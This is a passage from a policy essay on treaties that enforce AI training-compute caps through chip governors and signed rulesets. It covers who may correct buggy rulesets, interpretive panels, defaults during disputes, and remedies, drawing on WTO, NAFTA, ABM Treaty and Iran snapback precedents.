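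A ruling would have some value even if A could veto the patch. The treaty could require approvers to sign within 14 days of a ruling, which would make refusal a breach. A could still refuse, but it would be harder for A to present its refusal as a technical disagreement, and easier for B and C to justify sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers agreements in which states can't halt each other's chips by withholding keys, and expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply. A state that defied a public ruling would risk its reputation.

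### Is the patch a correction or an amendment?

Requiring fewer signatures for a correction than for an amendment would weaken A's veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a detailed draft of an AI treaty, follows that example. It proposes an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body beneath it. Amendments need a consensus of the council. The technical body can change definitions and methods, but any council member can veto its changes. One member can therefore block either kind of change, but a technical change takes effect unless someone objects, while an amendment needs every member's active support. In an emergency, the technical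 body's director can change a training limit immediately. That change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so members regain their veto by then.

If the rule were enforced on a chip, A would argue that the patch is an amendment and needs A's signature. The governor can't settle that argument, because it can detect which part of the software has changed but not the change's legal effect. Lowering the cap from 10²⁶ to 9×10²⁵ changes one number in a parameter file, but it takes away a right that every state had. Fixing the double-counting bug might require rewriting much of the counter without changing any state's obligations. A smaller majority for parameter changes is reasonable only if the states have agreed in advance to every value in the permitted range.

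Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, a rule under which updates can only make a ruleset more permissive. A ratchet would avoid the argument and allow corrections for over-blocking, but it would prevent corrections for under-blocking, including the patch that B and C want.

Agreed test cases would be a better guide. A treaty could define a correction as a patch that changes the answer to at least one case in its annex from wrong to right and leaves every other answer unchanged. The repair for double counting would qualify. If the annex contained no case about discarded data, somebody would still have to decide whether a patch that counts such data corrects the code or changes what the states agreed to. The Vienna Convention's correction procedure would not help, because it stalls if even one state objects.

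Lawyers have had the same argument about treaties that contain no code. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can adopt binding interpretations of its agreements by a three-quarters majority, but must not use them to undermine the amendment procedure. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, describes how the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, tried to obtain one in 1999, by a vote if necessary. The United States blocked it, arguing that the Europeans were in effect asking for an amendment. *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (2021), which drafts an interpretation of the WTO's voting rules, recommends adopting it by consensus to avoid this dispute. But requiring consensus would let any member veto the interpretation, which the three-quarters rule was supposed to prevent.

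### The WTO's unused power

Under Article IX:2 of the WTO's founding agreement, only WTO members, acting together in the Ministerial Conference or the General Council, can adopt these interpretations. For most trade rules, they also need a recommendation from the council that oversees the relevant agreement.

Lamp found that the members had not adopted any in 30 years. Some of the drafters intended this. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, recalled that the United States and some of its allies feared that developing countries would use votes to undo parts of the deal, so they had the provisions written "in a way to ensure they would not be usable".

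A long dispute over "zeroing" shows the harm caused by the lack of interpretations. Countries may charge extra duties on goods that exporters "dump", or sell abroad below their normal price. Suppose one sale is 10 below the normal price and another is 10 above it. The margins of dumping are 10 and −10, so the average is zero. An authority that uses zeroing counts the −10 as 0 and finds an average of 5. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled against zeroing in a case India brought against the European Communities.

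The Europeans, the United States and Canada had all believed that the rules allowed zeroing. But the Europeans accepted the ruling, and Canada eventually did too. The United States thought it had already won the right to use zeroing by making concessions in earlier negotiations, and it would not make more to get that right back. Countries that benefited from the ruling saw no reason to give it up without getting concessions in return. A Canadian negotiator told Lamp that a clarification would have been nice, "But we're not paying."

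The United States spent years trying to get the WTO's Appellate Body to change its position, then blocked new appointments until too few judges remained to hear appeals. Lamp argues that this backlash would not have happened if WTO members had interpreted their own rules.

State A would be in much the same position as the countries that benefited from the zeroing ruling. Once a bug or a favourable reading is in the ruleset, the state that gains from it can demand concessions for giving it up. States would therefore do better to settle foreseeable questions before anyone knows whom the answers will favour.

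The WTO may yet use its power to interpret its own rules. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, describes an American proposal to interpret the essential security exception so that each state would decide for itself whether the exception applied. A tribunal would only note that the state had invoked it. A similar reading of a chip treaty would let each government decide whether its own training runs were exempt. Under the procedures that Naidu sets out, an amendment that changes members' rights generally binds only those that accept it, while an interpretation needs the support of three quarters of the members and does not exempt the rest. A large majority might therefore be tempted to present a change as an interpretation.

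### NAFTA's three ministers

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let foreign investors bring claims against Canada, Mexico and the United States before arbitrators. Its Free Trade Commission consisted of the three countries' trade ministers, who acted by consensus. Their interpretations of the agreement bound the arbitrators.

Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, brought a claim against Canada. Article 1105 entitled investors to treatment in accordance with international law, "including fair and equitable treatment". On 10 April 2001 the arbitrators held that fairness was a separate requirement, beyond what international law required, and that Canada had breached it.

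Less than four months later, the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) said that Article 1105 required no more than the minimum standard in customary international law. Canada sent the notes to the arbitrators, who had not yet decided how much Canada owed.

The arbitrators asked whether Canada was judging its own case, since it had lost the case and was one of the three governments that issued the note. The company argued that the ministers had really amended the treaty by adding "customary" before "international law". An amendment would have needed formal approval in each country. Canada replied that arbitrators had no authority to question whatever the commission called an interpretation. The NAFTA arbitral tribunal's *Award in Respect of Damages* (2002) rejected that argument and held that the arbitrators had a duty to decide for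 themselves whether the note was an interpretation.

Canada still lost, but the award was only $527,000 on a claim for $500 million, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page. The note remained in place, but its status was still disputed. Four years later, Brower observed in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA* that tribunals and commentators had taken both sides.

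The commission could act quickly because it had only three members and, on this question, they all wanted to limit claims against themselves. Those who approve a chip ruleset would usually have opposing interests. If they did agree, they could sign a new ruleset the same day, and the chips would apply it even if an arbitrator questioned whether it was an amendment.

### The ABM Treaty and its commission

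The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles and banned developing or testing space-based ones. The two countries expected that future systems might use "other physical principles", such as lasers. They agreed to discuss limits on those through the treaty's procedures for consultation and amendment, according to a narrative that the Danish website Fredsakademiet publishes with the treaty text. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise questions about compliance. The commission had no independent members and could do only what both governments agreed to.

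In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty, under which the United States could develop and test space-based defences if they relied on new principles. This suited President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics were scathing, and in *SDI and the ABM Treaty* Irish quotes a columnist who thought the reading should embarrass "the most brazen lawyer in town". But he also quotes a Pentagon official who was astonished by how far the treaty's words differed from what people said it meant.

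The new reading had little practical effect at first. In a memo that month, Paul Nitze (1985), a senior adviser on arms control, urged the administration to reassure Congress and its allies that it would keep the programme within the narrower limits. Reagan's directive *NSDD 192* called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within its existing plan.

This restraint limited testing. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that engineers had redesigned one test, originally an interception, "to miss". He wanted to settle the question of the broader reading without "haggling with the Soviets". The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 261* records that in early 1987 the White House asked the Pentagon to list the tests that would need the broader reading.

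The commission could not have resolved the disagreement without the consent of the government that had caused it. It did better when both sides wanted an answer. In August 1997, at the end of its 55th session, it announced agreement on how to distinguish prohibited defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). By then the participants were the United States and four former Soviet republics, and the talks had taken years. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The agreements had still not entered into force.

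If every party must sign a change to the ruleset, whichever reading the engineers coded first will be hard to replace, whether or not it is the better one. In 1985, only domestic politics and worried allies kept the United States to the narrower reading of the treaty, since nothing physically prevented the tests. If governors had enforced the treaty through signed rulesets, and the ruleset had followed the narrower reading, Washington would have needed a Soviet signature to change it. But Moscow would have had just as much trouble changing a ruleset that already followed the broader reading.

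| Body | Voting rule | What it decided | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO members under Article IX:2 | Three quarters of members, though in practice they seek consensus | Nothing in 30 years | Tribunals interpreted the rules instead, until the United States stopped the appeals |
| NAFTA Free Trade Commission | Consensus of three ministers | A narrower standard of protection for investors | It stayed in place, but arbitrators and scholars disputed whether it was an interpretation |
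| Standing Consultative Commission | Agreement of all parties | Nothing on the 1985 reading; a line between types of missile defence in 1997 | The 1997 agreements never entered into force |

### Who should sit on the body?

A body that interprets the rule for chips needs both lawyers and engineers. Lawyers alone might adopt a reading that no governor can apply, such as one that depends on why a laboratory discarded its data, while engineers alone would be tempted to favor whatever is easiest to measure. A mixed panel could attach a test case to each ruling to show programmers exactly what result the new code must produce.

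States should choose the panel's members but not decide individual cases. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the Executive Council determines by consensus whether a state has broken the agreement, so if the United States accused China, or the reverse, the accused state could block the finding. The draft requires states to answer each other's concerns within five days, but that deadline doesn't help if the accused can veto the finding. Independent experts, like those on the Radio Regulations Board, would avoid that problem, especially if members stood aside from cases about their own country.

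Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when AI had become safe enough to relax an agreement's limits. States and experts might weigh risks such as unemployment and rogue AI differently, so governments could see the council as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join. States should find it easier to delegate a much narrower question, such as whether discarded data counts towards a cap.

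The WTO's rule for adopting tribunal reports keeps some political control without giving each state a veto. Members adopt a report automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under the same rule in a chip treaty, A, B and C could together overturn an interpretation that none of them wanted, but A could not do so alone.

The treaty should also keep the panel separate from routine technical meetings. A WTO committee once adopted principles for international product standards, and the WTO's Appellate Body later treated them as an agreement about what a treaty meant. Lamp describes a backlash from members who wanted committee work to remain practical and free of legal consequences. Engineers would probably say less about the bugs they found if they thought their meeting notes might become binding law.

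### Should it hold a signing key?

If the panel has no key, its rulings have legal force but reach the chips only when the approvers cooperate. Making the panel a fourth approver under a unanimity rule would be worse, because it could block new rulesets but could not override A's veto.

At the other extreme, the panel could control the chips directly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a verifier approves each job in advance and chips run only the jobs it has signed. A ruling could then take effect with the next job. But few governments would give an international panel that much control, because the verifier might need substantial access to laboratories' algorithms and would have power over their daily work.

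A more limited key could solve the problem of A's veto. The treaty could set these requirements for the three approvers:

- an amendment needs all three states;
- a correction needs the panel and any two states;
- an extension needs any two states.

If A refuses the patch, B and C can install it with the panel's signature, and A needs help from one of them to keep the old ruleset running. B and C can't disguise an amendment as a correction unless the panel cooperates, and the panel can't change anything alone. The governor uses the panel's signature to determine whether a file is a correction. Petrie and Aarne's method could support these requirements because the code that checks signatures can apply more complex rules than a simple count.

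A file that the panel signed as a correction must not be able to change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. Otherwise, two states and a compromised panel could take permanent control. The governor would therefore have to keep the code that checks signatures separate from the code that counts operations, and accept changes to the signature-checking code only if all three states approved. The panel could also divide its key among members in different countries, so that no single government could seize it or force one person to sign.

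A would still be giving up part of its veto. If B and C were close allies, they would always have the two signatures they needed, and A's only protection against a false correction would be the panel's independence. A state in that position might reasonably prefer unanimity, even though some bugs would last longer.

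## What should the chips do while a dispute is pending?

A treaty needs a default for the weeks or years between a complaint about a ruleset and a decision on it. During that time, a forbidden training run may finish, or a laboratory whose lawful run has stopped may fall months behind. The best default depends on whether the complaint is that the chips allow too much or block too much.

### Four possible defaults

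The simplest default is to leave the disputed ruleset running. Another option is to lock every chip until the states agree. The chips could also fall back on the baseline ruleset, which permits only limited work. Or the governors could log jobs that fail the disputed check instead of stopping them.

| Default | Under-blocking | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the disputed ruleset | The forbidden run can finish | The lawful run stays stopped |
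| Lock every chip | The forbidden run stops, and so does all lawful work | The lawful run stays stopped, and everyone else's work stops too |
| Baseline ruleset | The forbidden run stops, along with other large runs | A large lawful run stays stopped, but small and pre-approved jobs continue |
| Suspend the check and log | No help, because the check already lets the run through | The lawful run resumes, but so can runs that the check rightly stops |

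While a dispute is pending, nobody knows which side is right, but the kind of complaint is clear. Either an operator wants to run a job that its chips block, or a state wants to stop a job that another state's chips allow. A treaty can therefore set a different default for each.

Suspending the check for everyone when an operator complains is broader than necessary. Petrie and colleagues describe governors that allow certain training runs only if an authority has signed a licence for that specific run. An interpretive panel could sign such a licence for the disputed job and leave the check in force for all others.

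Stopping a job is harder because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any command to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to shut a chip off is to make it depend on a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. With three-month rulesets, an accused laboratory could have almost three months left to finish its run. Weekly licences would cut that to about a week.

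The accused state could also offer to stop the disputed activity. Petrie and colleagues suggest "binding commitments", in which an owner commits its chips to a ruleset for a fixed time and can prove to others that it cannot revoke the commitment. A state confident in its reading could commit its chips to the stricter reading for 60 days while the panel decided. The offer would reassure other states much less if they suspected it had more chips elsewhere.

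### What a baseline ruleset would allow

Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because it guarantees some computing whatever the approvers do. It could allow any work on a small cluster of chips if the governors can confirm the cluster's size and that its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one. It could also allow particular jobs on clusters of any size if the authorities had signed them in advance as safe. These might include answering questions with a specified model and its safeguards, or running a common simulation. A weather service could then keep producing forecasts during an unrelated dispute.

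This would make the expiry of a ruleset much less frightening. Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline that allows most work other than AI research could remove the need to extend old rulesets. But they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline is little better than a lock-down for a laboratory with a large training run.

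Bugs in the baseline would also be very hard to remove. A chip on the baseline can keep working without updates, so the states cannot force its owner to install a repair. An owner who found a loophole might even let the current ruleset expire on purpose to fall back on the baseline. Signing a model as safe carries a similar risk, since people may discover what it can do only after years of use. Petrie and Aarne add that the right level is hard to choose, because a generous baseline weakens the treaty and a very strict one is almost the same as no baseline. They expect the baseline to be too difficult for early governors, so the first treaties might have to do without it.

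### The cost of stopping and the risk of waiting

Suppose a governor stops a run on 100,000 chips for 90 days, about one ruleset lifetime. The laboratory loses

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $432 million, or $4.8 million a day. The true loss could be lower if the chips can do other work in the meantime, or much higher if a competitor releases a similar model first.

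Letting the run continue also has a drawback if the run turns out to be forbidden. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the same chips perform about 1.2×10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A laboratory could therefore start and finish a run above a cap of 10²⁶ while a single ruleset is in force.

A simple comparison is to stop the run if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the run is forbidden, H is the harm if a forbidden run finishes, and C is the cost of delaying a lawful one. With C at $432 million, the threshold for H depends heavily on p.

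| Probability that the run is forbidden | Stop it if the harm would exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $42.8 billion |
| 10% | $3.9 billion |
| 50% | $432 million |

Governments that feared a catastrophe from advanced AI would set H far above any of these figures and stop the run on slight suspicion. But in the dispute over discarded data, the larger total is only 6% above the cap. A model trained with 1.06×10²⁶ operations is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one trained with 9.9×10²⁵, so most of the harm would be to the treaty's credibility. A suspected run of 10²⁷ operations could be much more dangerous. The default could therefore be to stop a run only if the complaint, if correct, would put it well above the cap.

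For a run close to the cap, the states could let the work continue but keep the resulting model locked. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule that would prevent models from training runs above a certain size from ever moving to a device without a governor. The same rule could keep the disputed model's weights encrypted on governed chips until the panel decides. The laboratory would lose little time if the run was lawful, and the approvers could sign a ruleset that blocks the model from running if the run was forbidden.

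The quarantine rule would have to be in the ruleset before the dispute began, or the laboratory could copy the half-trained model before the rule took effect. It would also have to restrict use of the model inside the data centre. Even then it would be fragile, because an attacker may need to compromise only one device to get a model out, as Aarne and Petrie note. It also wouldn't protect against dangers that arise during training.

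### Court time and chip time

International courts take far longer than 90 days. Costa Rica's case against Nicaragua over navigation rights, for example, took the International Court of Justice almost four years. At $4.8 million a day, keeping 100,000 chips idle that long would cost about $7 billion. In practice the laboratory would use the chips for other work, or its government would leave the treaty.

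The court can order interim measures much sooner if it appears to have jurisdiction and waiting could cause irreparable harm. In the LaGrand case, it did so the day after Germany applied. In March 2022, it took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. Arizona still carried out the execution, and Russia continued the war.

Arbitrators can often order interim measures too, but the parties may need months to appoint them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a standing tribunal in Hamburg order such measures while an arbitral panel is still forming. In 2013, a month after the Netherlands asked it to act, the tribunal ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and its crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million.

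A chip treaty could copy both the standing tribunal and the bond. A state that wanted to stop another state's run would deposit $4.8 million for each day of the stoppage and lose the money if the run proved lawful. English courts usually impose a similar condition on anyone who asks for an interim injunction. The bond would discourage complaints meant only to slow a rival, though a rich government might consider the delay worth the price.

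Interim orders would probably favour states that want to stop a training run over laboratories that want to restart one. Courts are usually reluctant to call a loss irreparable if money can make up for it. A laboratory's loss from idle chips can be valued at market prices, but a model is harder to undo once it has been trained.

### The Iran deal's deadlines and snapback

States have already written a default that takes effect unless they vote to stop it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and attached it as an annex. The text published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2015) sets out a dispute procedure with a deadline for almost every step:

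1. A party takes its complaint to a Joint Commission of the parties, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers can then have another 15 days. Alongside or instead of them, a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion.
3. The Joint Commission considers that opinion for up to 5 days.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied and considers the failure significant, it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.
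5. The Security Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

The whole procedure takes at most 65 days unless the parties agree to extend a stage. In the chip example, 65 idle days would cost $312 million.

The last step, which became known as "snapback", reversed the usual burden, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but here the Council had to vote to keep the sanctions off, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that. Members could not stop the sanctions from returning by declining to propose a resolution, because the Council's president has to put one forward if nobody else does within ten days, according to Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council.

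The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance". A draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that a week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

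Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned. They mainly argue that the three European governments skipped the early stages. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) states that the Joint Commission never met to consider the Europeans' complaint of January 2020, so the Europeans had no right to go to the Council. China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) adds that the Europeans had stopped performing their own side of the deal. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good.

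France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) replies that the three countries triggered the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator acknowledged this the same day. It also says they followed the resolution "to the letter". Britain had told the Council in September that the resolution required only a notification. If snapback was valid, it also cancelled the October expiry date.

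Both sides have textual support. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, notes that paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only the notification and the 30 days, which supports the Europeans. But under paragraph 37 of the annexed deal, the notification should describe the complaining state's efforts "to exhaust the dispute resolution process". Sedehi also points out that the Europeans once used the exhaustion argument against Iran. The claim that a state in breach cannot invoke the procedure is weaker, because the International Court of Justice has generally been cautious about such arguments.

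Events in 2020 left this question open. A timeline by Iran Watch shows that the Europeans triggered the procedure on 14 January and the period for discussion had become indefinite by 4 February. The deal allowed extensions by consensus but did not specify whether an open-ended one would ever count as exhausting the stage.

In June 2026, the permanent members of the UN Security Council still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force, and Liberia proposed temporary reporting by the UN Secretariat to fill the oversight gap, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council spent a year unable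 to agree on experts to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the monitoring mandate.

Snapback could restore sanctions without a vote in favour, but governments still had to enforce them and could refuse if they thought it had been triggered invalidly. A chip whose permission lapsed after a complaint would stop even if the complaint was invalid.

A chip treaty should therefore use a trigger that a governor can check. A governor can verify a signature, but it cannot determine whether a state tried in good faith to settle a dispute. The panel could sign a certificate at the end of each stage, and the governors could reject any complaint that lacks the full set of certificates. The treaty should also provide that a stage ends on its deadline even if the responsible body never meets. Otherwise a state could block the procedure by staying away.

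### Proving the chip wrong without revealing the work

To show that a governor made a mistake, an operator may have to reveal what its chips were doing. For a leading laboratory, that may be its most valuable secret, and a military user might prefer to lose the case rather than disclose it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using a small, harmless job that sets off the same false alarm, which would work well for the double-counting bug. The laboratory could have two groups of chips pass random numbers back and forth, and anyone with governed chips could repeat the test. But the test proves only that the check can fail, not that it failed on the secret run. It might justify suspending the check, but it would be weak evidence for a compensation claim. Some bugs also can't be reproduced with a small job, such as an error that appears only when a very large cluster summarises its counts.

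Sealed logs would provide evidence about the run. In one version, the governor takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. If a dispute arises, the laboratory hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. The hashes would expose any alteration to the snapshots. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the logs could stay in the data centre, like an aircraft's black box, unless there is an incident, or that regulators could see them after a delay, when the secrets they contain are less valuable.

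A simpler log that lists only the operations a chip performs should be fairly easy to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes a second, or roughly 78 gigabytes over 90 days, which would fit on an ordinary drive. Reading the logs would be harder than storing them. An audit could take skilled engineers a long time, especially if the laboratory had designed its work to be confusing, and the auditors would learn the laboratory's methods.

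The panel might be able to get an answer without seeing the log. Petrie and colleagues describe tests of AI models in which the governor hides each side's material from the other and reveals only the result. Other researchers have built a prototype with confidential computing. A panel could similarly send in a program that recounts a sealed log under each state's reading and returns only the totals. In the dispute over discarded data, the totals would be 9.7×10²⁵ and 1.06×10²⁶. But the program would need to identify the discarded samples, and if the log doesn't record why the laboratory generated them, someone would have to question its staff.

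Logs also allow old runs to be rechecked with better software. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically updating the automated checks and applying them to past logs, so that a government that fooled the original check would still risk being caught by each later version. This would deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, but would do little against one willing to be caught once its model is finished. The updated checks can also find only what the governor recorded.

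In a case of under-blocking, the accused laboratory holds most of the evidence and benefits from staying silent. The treaty could let the panel assume the worst if a log is missing or doesn't match its hash. It could also require laboratories to account for the whole capacity of their data centres, including idle time, which governors can verify. This would prevent a laboratory from leaving out chips whose work it wanted to hide.

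### Remedies for a lawful run that the chips stopped

The first remedy is to let the training run continue, under a corrected ruleset or a licence for that job. Laboratories routinely save copies of a model during training, so the run can usually resume from the latest one. The lost time can't be recovered, so the obvious remedy for it is financial compensation.

It is unclear who would owe compensation. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state must make reparation for harm caused by its own breach, and a bug that every approver missed is probably not a breach by any state. A treaty would therefore need a compensation fund. If three approvers contributed equally, the 90-day stoppage would cost each $144 million. Paying a fixed rate per chip-hour would be crude, but a claim for lost profits would be speculative and would require the laboratory to reveal its plans.

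Once the panel had found an error, any further delay would be deliberate. An approver that refused to sign the repair could then owe the full $4.8 million a day by itself, which would give it a reason to sign.

### Remedies for a forbidden run that the chips allowed

Money is less useful here because the model already exists. If the treaty forbids large training runs only for models that have not passed agreed safety tests, the laboratory can at least have the model tested late, under the governors' supervision. If the model passes, the laboratory would still have broken the rule, but the remaining danger would be small. If it fails, the states can quarantine it or order the laboratory to delete it, with the limits already described.

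The states can also take away the time the laboratory gained. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its target lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne of excess. A cap on individual training runs has no allowance to reduce, but the states could require idle time instead. In the example, 100,000 chips need about 23 days to perform the extra 3×10²⁵ operations in a run of 1.3×10²⁶. At the Kyoto rate, the laboratory would leave those chips idle for about 30 days, and the governors could confirm the idleness.

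A laboratory that relied on the approved ruleset in good faith deserves milder treatment. The Iran deal protected contracts that companies had signed before sanctions returned, if the contracts were consistent with the deal and the UN resolutions. A chip treaty could similarly spare a laboratory the idle time if it finished its run before anyone complained and did not know about the bug. The model should still have to pass the tests, since its makers' honesty does not make it safer.
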